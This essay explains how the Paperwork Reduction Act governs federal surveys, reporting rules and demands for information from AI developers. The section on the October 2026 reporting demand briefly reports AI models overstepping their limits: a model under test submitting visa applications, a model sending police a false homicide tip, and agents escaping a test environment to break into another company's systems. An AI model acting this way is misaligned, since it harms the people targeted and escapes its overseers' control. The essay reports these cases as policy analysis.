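# How the Paperwork Reduction Act Governs Federal Requests for Information about AI

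## How OIRA approves federal information collections

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a U.S. federal agency to get approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. The agency gets this approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the President's executive office that oversees spending and management across the agencies. Within OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the request. An agency that wants to send a questionnaire to a dozen AI developers goes through the same process as one that surveys hospitals or wheat farmers.

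The Paperwork Reduction Act is chapter 35 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents* (2024). OMB's rule for applying it is part 1320 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), available in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition.

### Where the Act came from

Congress first tried to coordinate federal questionnaires through the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which aimed to cut duplication and cost. Complaints kept growing, and in 1974 Congress set up a Commission on Federal Paperwork. Its recommendations led to the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which created OIRA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). In 1995 Congress replaced the Act's entire text, and that version, as amended, is the law today.

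OIRA also reviews draft regulations, under executive orders rather than the Paperwork Reduction Act. President Reagan began this review in 1981, and President Clinton's 1993 order, as amended, still governs it. Agencies send OIRA their "significant" draft rules, and OIRA has up to 90 days to examine their costs, benefits and consistency with the President's policies. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to the independent regulatory agencies, which earlier Presidents had left out. A President can change rule review by signing a new order, but only Congress can remove the requirement that agencies get OIRA's clearance for questionnaires. A draft rule that contains a reporting requirement may need both rule review and clearance under the Act.

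OIRA has a small staff for its workload. The Congressional Research Service counted 55 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year 2023, down from 90 in 1981. OIRA can have more than 1,000 collections under review and more than 10,000 approvals in force. It approves the vast majority of requests. The approval rate leaves out proposals that agencies drop before submitting them, so it is weak evidence that review is lenient. But it suggests that an agency with a serious proposal should worry more about delay and redrafting than about refusal.

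### The steps and the calendar

Clearance begins inside the agency, where program staff draft the questions and a separate office under the chief information officer reviews them. Under section 3506 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, that office must be independent enough of the program to judge the proposal fairly. It reviews why the agency needs the information, how the agency will collect it, and whether the agency has set aside the people and money to use the answers. Where appropriate, the office tests the questions in a pilot. It must also produce a specific, objectively supported estimate of the burden on respondents.

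Next the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It has to ask the public whether the collection is necessary and useful, whether the burden estimate is accurate, and how to make the questions clearer and answering easier. If the notice does not reproduce the questionnaire, the agency should allow more than 60 days or explain how to get a free copy. Companies that expect a survey can therefore read the draft and object to it months before the survey arrives.

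After the comment period closes, the agency revises the draft and assembles an information collection request. The request contains the questionnaire, the legal authority for it, a summary of the comments with the agency's response, and a supporting statement justifying the collection. A senior official certifies ten points, including that the information has practical utility and that the people who must answer will understand the wording. No later than the day it submits the request to OMB, the agency sends a second notice to the Federal Register, which gives the public 30 days to comment directly to OMB.

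OMB then has 60 days to decide, counted from receipt of the package or publication of the second notice, whichever comes later. It must allow at least 30 of those days for comment before deciding. According to OIRA's *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the office can approve the request with or without changes, disapprove it, or return it for breaking the procedural rules, and the agency can withdraw it at any point. OMB must publish its reasons when it disapproves a collection or orders a substantive change.

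When OIRA approves a collection, it assigns a control number made up of two four-digit codes joined by a hyphen. The first code identifies the agency and bureau, and the second identifies the collection. The agency must display the number on the questionnaire. If the form is electronic, the number must appear near the title or on the first screen.

The two comment periods add up to at least 90 days. The second runs during OMB's 60-day decision period, so the process takes at least 120 days if OMB uses its full time. For example, if an agency publishes its first notice on 1 March, comments close on 30 April. If the agency could submit the package and publish the second notice that same day, OMB could approve the survey on 30 May at the earliest and would have until 29 June. In practice, agencies take longer because they have to read the comments and revise the draft before submitting it. This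 timeline also excludes the work done before the first notice.

If OMB misses the 60-day deadline, the agency may infer approval under 44 U.S.C. § 3507. OMB must then assign a control number without further delay, though the rule requires the agency to request the number first. The agency may then collect the information for up to one year.

An ordinary approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the agency must invite public comment again and submit a new request at least 60 days before the control number expires, including an account of how it has used the information. The agency may continue collecting information while OMB considers the request, but it may not materially change the questions in the meantime without new approval. For a fast-moving subject, this restriction matters as much as the initial wait, because an agency with a new set of substantive questions must return to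 OMB even if its existing approval has two years left.

Reporting duties in a proposed regulation go through a different process. The agency combines the first comment period with the comment period on the rule and sends the proposal to OMB by the day of publication. OMB has 60 days to file public comments. If it had proper notice and filed none, it generally cannot disapprove a collection that the rule specifically requires, unless the agency substantially changes the collection in the final rule without giving OMB enough notice. If OMB did comment, the agency must respond in the final rule, and OMB may still disapprove the collection within 60 days of the final rule's publication if it finds the response unreasonable. Courts cannot review OMB's decision to approve such a collection or to take no action on it.

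### What OIRA looks for

Burden is the time, effort and money that people spend to produce information for an agency. Under 44 U.S.C. 3502, it includes reading the instructions, searching for data, buying or adapting systems, and filling in and sending the form. Agencies usually report it in hours per year. If 40 companies each needed 25 hours to answer each round of a quarterly survey, the burden would be 40 × 25 × 4, or 4,000 hours a year. The rule lets an agency leave out work that respondents would do anyway in the normal course of business, if it can show that the work is usual and customary. If a developer already keeps a log of its computing use, the agency would count the hours spent extracting and checking the figures, but perhaps not the hours spent keeping the log.

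The statute defines practical utility as the agency's ability to use information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful way. OMB's rule is stricter and requires actual usefulness, "not merely the theoretical or potential" kind. OMB also considers whether the agency has demonstrated a timely use. Under this wording, an agency that wants data because they might turn out to matter has a weak case. Its case is stronger if it can name the decision or published study it will use the answers for.

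The agency must also show that it could not reasonably get the information elsewhere, such as from another agency's files. To limit duplication, the U.S. Code allows OMB to name one agency to collect information for several others. OMB can also direct an agency to share what it has already collected, if other laws allow the disclosure. Officials who receive shared data have the same confidentiality duties, and face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure, as those who collected it.

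OIRA weighs these considerations to decide whether the collection's practical utility justifies its burden. If Congress or a court has specifically ordered a collection, OMB treats it as necessary and examines only the parts that the agency chose.

The eCFR text also contains a list of features that OMB will not approve unless the agency shows that a statute or some other substantial need requires them. Several could affect a survey of technology companies:

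- reports more often than once a quarter
- a deadline of less than 30 days for a written answer
- a statistical survey whose results cannot support valid conclusions about the whole group under study
- a demand for trade secrets or other confidential information, unless the agency has procedures to protect it.

### Emergency processing and generic clearance

An agency head can ask OMB for emergency processing. The agency must determine in writing that the collection is essential to its mission and that it needs the information before the normal periods would run out. It must also give one of three reasons why it cannot follow the normal procedure: doing so is reasonably likely to harm the public, something unanticipated has happened, or doing so would probably disrupt the collection or make the agency miss a deadline set by statute or a court. OMB answers within the time the agency requests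 and can shorten or waive the comment periods.

The statute and OMB's rule set different limits on how long an emergency approval can last. Congress raised the statutory limit from 90 to 180 days in 1996, but OMB's rule, written in 1995, still had the 90-day limit in August 2026. Both limits run from the date OMB receives the request. The old number probably remains only because nobody amended the rule, and the statute is the safer guide to the legal maximum. With 180 days, an agency that starts the ordinary 120-day process at once can, with little preparation, finish before the emergency approval expires. A 90-day approval would expire too soon if OMB took its full time.

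Generic clearance suits an agency that expects to run many similar surveys. In draft guidance, OMB (1999) described it as a master plan for one or more data collections. OMB reviews the plan in full, with the usual public notices, and then gives each survey only a quick review. The idea goes back to the Federal Reports Act, and OIRA supported several experiments with it in the 1980s.

Cass Sunstein, then the head of OIRA, promoted generic clearance in a memorandum to agency heads, Sunstein (2010), *Paperwork Reduction Act*. In a summary of OIRA's guidance, FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* described it as a route for voluntary, low-burden and uncontroversial requests, such as customer satisfaction surveys, focus groups and tests of survey methods. The public can comment on the agency's plan but not on each questionnaire, and may not see the particular questions until the agency sends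 them out. This matters little for a website feedback form but more for a detailed industrial survey. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a generic clearance for surveys that companies must answer.

### When a commission can overrule OMB

Most agencies have to accept a disapproval, although the agency head can ask OMB to reconsider if there is significant new information. Independent regulatory agencies led by two or more members, such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, can void a disapproval by majority vote of those members. They must certify the vote to OMB and explain their reasons, and OMB must then assign a control number without further delay. The override can last up to three years.

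The override requires a vote among several members, so an agency with a single head, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cannot use it, even though the Act lists the bureau as an independent regulatory agency. The Commerce Department cannot use it either. The override is part of the statute, so the 2025 order on rule review could not repeal it.

### The public protection provision

Under 44 U.S.C. § 3512, no one may be penalized for failing to comply with a covered information collection that lacks a valid control number. The same protection applies if the agency fails to tell respondents that they need not answer a collection without one. A respondent can raise this protection as a complete defense at any time, before the agency or in court.

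"Penalty" here covers fines and court judgments as well as the refusal or withdrawal of a license, grant or benefit. Under OMB's rule, an agency that uses an uncleared form to decide who qualifies for a benefit cannot turn someone away merely for leaving the form blank. It must let the person prove the same facts in another reasonable way. Anyone who doubts whether a request is valid can ask OMB to review it, and OMB must normally respond within 60 days.

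The defense applies only to collections that the Act covers. It can excuse a company's failure to supply or keep information, but not a failure to meet a regulation's other obligations. It also does not apply where a statute directly imposes the duty to report. The eCFR text gives as examples the duty to file a tax return and the duty to notify the government before exporting hazardous waste.

Federal appeals courts had already reached this result in tax prosecutions. In *United States v. Hicks* (1991), the Ninth Circuit did not let a man who had not filed returns use the defense, because Congress had imposed the duty to file in the tax code itself. The Eleventh Circuit ruled the same way in *United States v. Neff* (1992). Both courts applied the 1980 version of the Act, and OMB kept the distinction in its rule after Congress rewrote the Act in 1995.

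The defense has succeeded when an agency created the duty. In *United States v. Smith* (1989), the Ninth Circuit reversed the convictions of miners who had not filed an operating plan, because the requirement came from a Forest Service regulation that displayed no control number.

Many statutes fall between these cases. They authorize an agency to demand information but do not themselves require anyone to report it. A company has no duty to report until the agency issues its questions. On the reasoning of the tax cases, that duty comes from the agency's request, so a company should still be able to refuse without penalty to answer questions that lack a valid control number.

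## Which requests for AI information need a control number

A company can safely ignore an uncleared request only if the request is a "collection of information". Under the eCFR text of OMB's rule, that term covers identical questions put to ten or more persons, and identical reporting, recordkeeping or disclosure duties imposed on them. It includes requests for voluntary answers and for answers required to obtain a benefit. Whether a request about AI qualifies depends on who is asking, who the respondents are, how many there are, and whether they all face the same questions.

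### Who is asking

The Act binds federal agencies, including the executive and military departments, government corporations, independent regulatory agencies and other establishments in the executive branch. It does not bind Congress or the states. A Senate committee can therefore send the same letter to thirty AI companies without OIRA's approval. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, that require developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents". A state that collects those reports for its own purposes does not need a federal control number.

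The Act still applies when an agency has someone else collect the information. An agency "sponsors" a collection if it hires a contractor to send the questions, gets another agency to send them, or requires one private party to give information to another. If the Energy Department paid a consultancy to survey twenty data center operators, the survey would need a control number.

A university team with a federal grant can survey AI developers without clearance unless the agency specifically asked for the survey or the grant's terms require the agency's specific approval of the survey or its methods.

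### Who must answer, and whether the questions match

"Persons" include individuals, companies and state governments. A company's staff do not count separately, so a developer that passes a questionnaire to forty of its engineers is still one person. A separately incorporated subsidiary counts separately if the agency can reasonably expect the parent company to pass the questions on. Current federal employees do not count when they answer as part of their jobs, but former employees do.

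The rule covers requests in almost any format, including online forms, interview guides, telephone calls, contract terms and policy statements. An official who calls twelve AI companies and asks each of them the same six questions is conducting a collection and needs clearance. If she instead has an unscripted conversation with each company about its own systems, the questions are not identical and she needs no clearance, but the answers will be harder to compare.

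Under the Act, "information" does not normally include product samples or what an agency's own staff observe directly, although OMB can decide otherwise. On a plain reading, a government laboratory could test fifteen companies' models and record the results without a control number, and a model that a company hands over for testing might count as a product sample. But a standard form asking the same companies to describe their own test results would need clearance.

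### Duties to inform other people

The Act can apply to information that never reaches the government. In *Dole v. United Steelworkers* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a Labor Department rule that made employers tell workers about hazardous chemicals. OMB had rejected parts of the rule, and the Court held that OMB had no power to do so because the 1980 Act did not cover duties to inform third parties. Congress reversed that result in 1995 by adding disclosure to third parties and the public to the Act's definition of "collection of information."

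A federal regulation that made AI developers publish their safety test results would need a control number, even if no agency ever asked for a copy. An exception covers information that the government supplies for public disclosure. If an agency wrote a fixed warning that a chatbot is not human and required companies to display it, the exception would probably apply. It would not apply to a label giving each chatbot's measured error rate, because each company would have to produce the figure.

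### The ten-person threshold

An agency counts everyone to whom it addresses the same collection within any 12-month period. If it sends a form to six AI developers in March and to four more that December, the count is ten.

Two provisions stop an agency from relying on a small number of respondents to avoid clearance. The rule deems any requirement in a regulation of general applicability to involve ten or more persons, however few companies it reaches, so BIS needed clearance for its proposed AI reporting rule even though it expected 0 to 15 companies to report. The rule also presumes that a request to all or a substantial majority of an industry involves ten or more persons. "Presumes" is weaker than "deems", so an agency could probably rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the industry has only six companies.

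The Federal Trade Commission's studies of AI stayed below the Act's ten-person threshold. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission order companies to file special reports, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children.

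The two sets of orders went to twelve recipients in total, but the Commission does not have to add them together because they asked different questions and went out about twenty months apart. The second set would have reached ten on its own if the Commission had expected its seven recipients to pass the questions to three other separately incorporated affiliates. A recipient of the first set might have argued that five companies made up most of the industry under study. The Commission could have answered that only five companies received the orders. It could also have disputed how the industry was defined, since many other companies develop AI or sell cloud computing.

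The Commission limited its studies to five and seven companies, but its power to compel answers would not have exempted a larger study from clearance. The Act exempts an investigation of a specific company once the agency has opened a case file on that company. It also exempts certain compulsory demands that the Commission and the Justice Department use in law enforcement. But it still covers a general investigation of an industry. The Commission could therefore question twelve AI companies in twelve separate investigations without a control number, but would need one to send all twelve the same section 6(b) order.

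### Questions that agencies ask each other

Every year, most federal agencies must list their own uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) attributes this duty to the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Executive Order 13960 of 2020, and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, not to the Paperwork Reduction Act.

For the 2025 round, agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post public versions by 28 January 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt. The inventories cover AI that an agency is developing, buying, piloting or using, or has recently retired. Agencies could report collectively on twenty common uses, such as drafting documents, generating code and transcribing meetings, unless a particular use was "high-impact". For other uses, OMB asked what problem the AI was meant to solve, who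 supplied it, and what data was used to train or evaluate it. OMB asked further questions about high-impact systems already in full use, including whether the agency had tested the system beforehand and whether people could appeal its decisions.

OMB asked these identical questions of far more than ten agencies, but they generally need no control number because federal agencies and their employees do not count as persons under the Act. The same is true of most data calls, which are OMB's requests for figures or documents from across the government.

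The exclusion for questions to federal agencies does not apply if the answers are for "general statistical purposes", which the rule defines as statistical compilations of general public interest, such as those that show the status of federal programs. An inventory of federal AI systems probably falls outside that definition because it lists individual systems, and because OMB uses it to oversee agencies and the public uses it to see what agencies are doing. Someone could still argue that a published count of those systems is a statistical compilation. If OMB sent agencies a questionnaire only to produce statistics on AI adoption, it would have a harder time avoiding clearance.

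The exclusion also doesn't cover an agency's suppliers. An agency may not know what data went into a commercial model. If it sends the same form to ten or more vendors to fill that gap in its inventory, the form needs a control number because the agency is questioning companies.

### Vendors and open requests for comment

Federal purchasing has no general exemption. The rule lists contracts, requests for proposals and other procurement requirements among the forms a collection can take. An agency might attach a standard questionnaire on training data, security and testing to every AI purchase. If four different vendors answered it in each of three competitions in one year, the agency would have asked twelve companies identical questions and passed the threshold of ten, even though no single competition reached it. A contracting officer who asks three finalists about their own products stays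 below the threshold.

Once OMB has approved the questionnaire, the agency needs no further clearance to ask individual vendors to clarify their answers, as long as the follow-up questions are not standardized.

Open requests for comment usually fall outside the Act. A federal laboratory can publish a notice asking the public twenty questions about how the government should measure the risks of AI agents. The answers do not count as information under the rule as long as the laboratory fully considers comments from people who give no details about themselves beyond what is needed to identify them. If it refused to consider a developer's comment unless the developer also reported its computing capacity, it would lose the exception. An agency would also take a risk if it published an open notice and then emailed the same questions to fifteen chosen companies, because those emails would be hard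 to describe as a general solicitation.

This exception is much better suited to questions about opinion and policy than to a census of AI companies, because the agency cannot require companies to answer and will hear only from those that choose to respond.

### The October 2026 incident-reporting demand

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had formed in late September, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. Anthropic had just told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Philadelphia police had also received a false homicide tip from one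 of the company's models.

The statement cites no statute and sets no penalties, though it mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies and calls reporting a "critical national security obligation". The agreement that the companies signed in September was nonbinding (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*), although Trump called it "morally binding". The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Arnold and Llerena argued in July that even the state laws might not cover a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. On this evidence, the demand rests on a voluntary agreement and political pressure.

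The reporting rules for ordinary cyber incidents show how long it can take to carry out a legal mandate. Congress ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write these rules in 2022. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they were still awaiting White House review in November 2026, while the agency expanded its existing incident form.

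Within a week of the October statement, NIST, NSA and CISA issued federal guidance on AI incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the guidance also creates channels for telling the three agencies about incidents and near-misses. Separately, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process.

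The October statement displays no control number. If OIRA has cleared a form since then, the approval should appear on Reginfo.gov, where the office lists its reviews. Whether the demand needs a control number is a matter of interpretation, and lawyers could argue either side.

They could first dispute whether the Force is an agency. The Act's definition includes the Executive Office of the President. OMB's rule omits those words, though it covers any "other establishment in the executive branch". The Freedom of Information Act shares the statute's definition, and courts have read it to exclude bodies that only advise and assist the President. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, made up largely of senior officials with other jobs, was not an agency. The Super Intelligence Force looks similar. Its leaders are the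 Director of National Intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Michael. A company could reply that a body issuing orders to an industry does more than advise. The dispute would matter much less once the Pentagon or CISA began collecting the reports, because both are plainly covered.

The other parts of the definition are easier to meet. The Force addressed the whole industry, so the presumption of ten or more persons applies. It told every company to do the same thing, and a policy statement can contain a collection. The government's best argument is that the statement is too vague to be a reporting requirement, since it does not specify what a report must contain or where to send it. It also does not define "immediately." In the Philadelphia case, Hoefer noted, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic discovered it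 in late September, and the police heard in early October. A standard form would have to settle these points and would remove most of the doubt about whether the Act applies. The voluntary guidance would not be exempt just because it is voluntary, but the Act is less likely to cover an invitation to notify the government in one's own words than a form with set questions.

OMB's rule exempts intelligence activities but not national security in general. A presidential order defines intelligence activities as the work that intelligence agencies do under that order. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Force, and the National Security Agency helped write the guidance, so reports to an intelligence agency might qualify. The case for exempting reports to Michael's office, CISA or NIST would be weaker, because none of these is an intelligence agency. The exemption for investigations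 would cover questions to Anthropic about its visa applications if an agency had opened a case file, but it would not cover a standing demand on every AI company.

If the Force wants a standard form, it could run out of time for ordinary clearance. According to Stan, its charter gave it 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Ordinary clearance requires at least 90 days of public comment, so an agency that had not published its first notice by 14 November would need emergency processing to finish in time.

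The government has begun to offer companies a reason to report, though Hoefer observed that a candid report can help a regulator or plaintiff show what a company knew and when. An unnamed administration official told Eastland that officials from the Force recommended on 12 November that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months and possibly longer. If agencies gave that protection only to companies that filed a standard report, the Act would cover the report as fully as a compulsory one, because filing it would be a condition of a benefit.

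Emil Michael said he would use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. If an agency denied a company an export license for not filing an incident report that required a control number but lacked one, the company could invoke the Act's public protection provision. That defense would not apply if the agency denied the license because it considered the model itself dangerous.

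## Defense Production Act surveys of AI developers

BIS sent AI developers a mandatory standard questionnaire on 26 January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It relied for both on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which the Act defines to include critical infrastructure, homeland security and space as well as military production. According to BIS's Federal Register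 notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the President delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603, and the department delegated it to BIS.

Section 705 authorizes questions but does not itself require companies to report anything, so the public protection provision should cover a company that ignores a BIS survey lacking a required control number. BIS repeated that provision in the same notice.

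The government may not publish or disclose companies' survey answers unless the President determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually uses this power to study supply chains. It had run nearly 100 surveys and assessments since 1986, on subjects including rocket propulsion, health care products and strategic materials, according to its *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*. Congress ordered the microelectronics survey, which went to roughly 1,000 organizations. The sample survey cover page in BIS regulations shows the control number, the burden estimate and the expiration date. Companies can ask for extensions, which generally last no more than two weeks.

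### The executive order and the January 2024 survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report three things in particular:

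- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

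The order gave the department 90 days to impose these requirements. On the 88th day, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It could not have obtained a new clearance in that time without emergency processing.

BIS probably conducted the January 2024 survey under an approval it already held. Control number 0694-0119 is a generic clearance for "National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement* for the 2025 renewal request names five surveys conducted since the previous extension. One is a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", and the others covered drug ingredients, influenza vaccines, older types of semiconductor and microelectronics. The statement gives no dates, but the January 2024 survey is the obvious match for the AI entry.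 Individual filings under this number should be on Reginfo.gov, and one for the AI survey would confirm the match and show how many hours BIS expected the survey to take.

### The proposed quarterly reports

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. BIS therefore proposed a permanent reporting rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment.

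Two technical thresholds determined who had to report. One applied to any training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The other applied to any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at 40% of that speed. BIS would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a reportable model within about a month, even if they had no plans to do so.

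BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

The rule would have covered U.S. citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under U.S. law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. It could have applied to a university, but BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. BIS wrote that the order's minimum threshold was higher than the computing used for all or virtually all models then in use.

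Companies would have reported in two stages. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year, a company would have emailed BIS a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 calendar days. The questions had to cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS could add others. It was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons.

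A company would have had 14 days to correct an answer that BIS found incomplete and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, and could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row.

The quarterly notices and the 30-day deadline stayed just within OMB's limits. The seven-day deadline was probably acceptable too, because it applied only to clarifications of individual answers. It is less clear whether the 14-day deadline for corrections was acceptable. BIS could have described a correction as completing an answer that was already due, but a company asked to redo a long technical response might have disagreed.

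### The 5,000-hour estimate

BIS planned to reuse control number 0694-0119 for the rule rather than seek a new one. It estimated that the AI survey would take 5,000 hours a year across "all new respondents", so the average time per company depends on how many companies respond.

| Companies reporting | Average hours per company per year | Average hours per company per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 |
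| 10 | 500 | 125 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its comment on the rule, mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum for each company. BIS expected at most 15 companies, so dividing the 5,000 hours by 15 gives the lowest average that fits the estimate. One company might have spent less than 333 hours if others spent more. BIS may also have meant "new respondents" to exclude companies that had already answered the January survey, in which case fewer companies would have shared the 5,000 hours and the average would have been higher.

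The Chamber and other industry commenters argued that 5,000 hours was too low, but none offered an alternative figure. It is hard to judge who was right. Eighty-three hours is about two weeks of one employee's time. That might be enough for a company with one model and few changes since its last report, but it looks low for one that has to assemble test results on several models, describe its security, and have lawyers check every answer. However, BIS could have left the tests themselves out of its estimate if it could show that companies would run them anyway.

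The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the AI reports would not require any change to the burden estimate for the whole clearance. In its renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours a year in total. The AI reports would have amounted to about 1.6% of that total, but each AI company would have spent at least 30 times as long as the average respondent.

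The 308,000 hours are also a poor measure of what BIS collects. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review* (2016) gave the same numbers of respondents and hours nine years earlier. To reach 28,000 respondents, BIS would need to run 28 surveys the size of the microelectronics survey every year, yet it told OMB that it conducts at most three assessments at a time. Unless its other surveys are far larger, much of the clearance is unused, and the unused hours would cover almost any survey of a few AI companies. The 1.6% figure therefore explains why BIS saw no need to revise its total, but it is little evidence of whether the AI reports were burdensome.

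The bureau's cost estimate has a similar weakness. The bureau valued respondents' time at $57.78 an hour, the starting salary for a mid-level federal employee. At that rate, 5,000 hours would cost about $289,000, or roughly $19,000 for each of 15 companies. AI developers would pay their security engineers and lawyers considerably more than $57.78 an hour.

### The argument over the generic clearance

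The first argument for the generic clearance is speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to get a separate approval for each industry study, a process it said "can require a considerable amount of time". BIS asks different industries similar questions in most of its surveys, so a full public process for each one would repeat much of the same work. The argument is strong for the January 2024 survey because the President's deadline left no time for ordinary clearance.

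It is weaker for the proposed rule, because BIS could have sent OMB a draft questionnaire along with the rule in September 2024 and had both reviewed together, with little or no extra delay. BIS would have had to write the questions earlier, though, and get OMB's approval for each substantive change. A generic clearance would have made it easier to update the questions as models changed.

The law protects the confidentiality of a company's answers because BIS collects them under section 705. That is a reason to use section 705, but not to prefer one kind of clearance over another, since the same protection would have applied under a new control number. Publishing the blank questionnaire would not have revealed any company's answers. It might have shown outsiders which capabilities worried the government, but BIS had already named the most sensitive ones in its proposal.

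The main objection is that BIS would have used a clearance designed for supply-chain surveys to ask about the safety of AI models. The bureau told OMB that most surveys under 0694-0119 cover employment, finances, production, research, investment and similar matters, and that some include "a few non-standard questions" for a particular industry. A questionnaire about red-team results and the security of model weights would have consisted mostly of non-standard questions. BIS also said it conducted its surveys "on occasion", but the AI rule would have required developers to report every quarter.

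BIS did connect the questions to the industrial base. It argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would need reliable models that adversaries could not easily disable or steal, and that the government had to know whether to support the development of particular kinds of model. This reasoning works well for questions about security and reliability, but less well for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. BIS said the results would show whether the government had to invest in defenses against such capabilities. This was a possible use for the information, but BIS did not give a specific decision or a date, and OMB could reasonably have asked for both.

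The public would also have had no chance to comment on the exact questions, because BIS planned to send them to each company only after the company gave notice. Commenters knew the subjects but could not judge whether a question was clear, whether it duplicated something else, or how long it would take to answer. This made the 5,000-hour estimate hard to check, and may be one reason the critics offered no alternative.

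The proposal was subject to some scrutiny. The public could comment on the thresholds, timetable and subjects, which is more than it can usually do for a survey under a generic clearance. BIS also treated the rule as a significant regulatory action, so OIRA would have reviewed it under the executive order on rulemaking. The bureau normally asks companies in the industry to test a draft survey before it goes to OMB. Because there are so few AI developers, many of the likely respondents could have taken part, but researchers, smaller companies and the general public would not have.

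On balance, BIS had a good reason to use the generic clearance for an urgent first survey. For a permanent rule, it could have published a draft of the core questions and sought a separate clearance with little delay. It could then have asked individual companies non-standard follow-up questions without further OMB approval.

### What remains after the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and none appears to have followed. A proposed rule is not binding, so AI companies never had to start the quarterly reports. Consistent with this, the 2025 renewal notice for 0694-0119 still described the collection as occasional and did not mention quarterly reporting.

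The revocation ended the instruction to survey AI developers but not the power to do so, which comes from section 705 and from Executive Order 13603, issued more than a decade before the AI order. BIS could send AI companies another survey without a new executive order, provided it had a valid clearance and could present the survey as a study of the industrial base. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to a release carried by Newsroom America.

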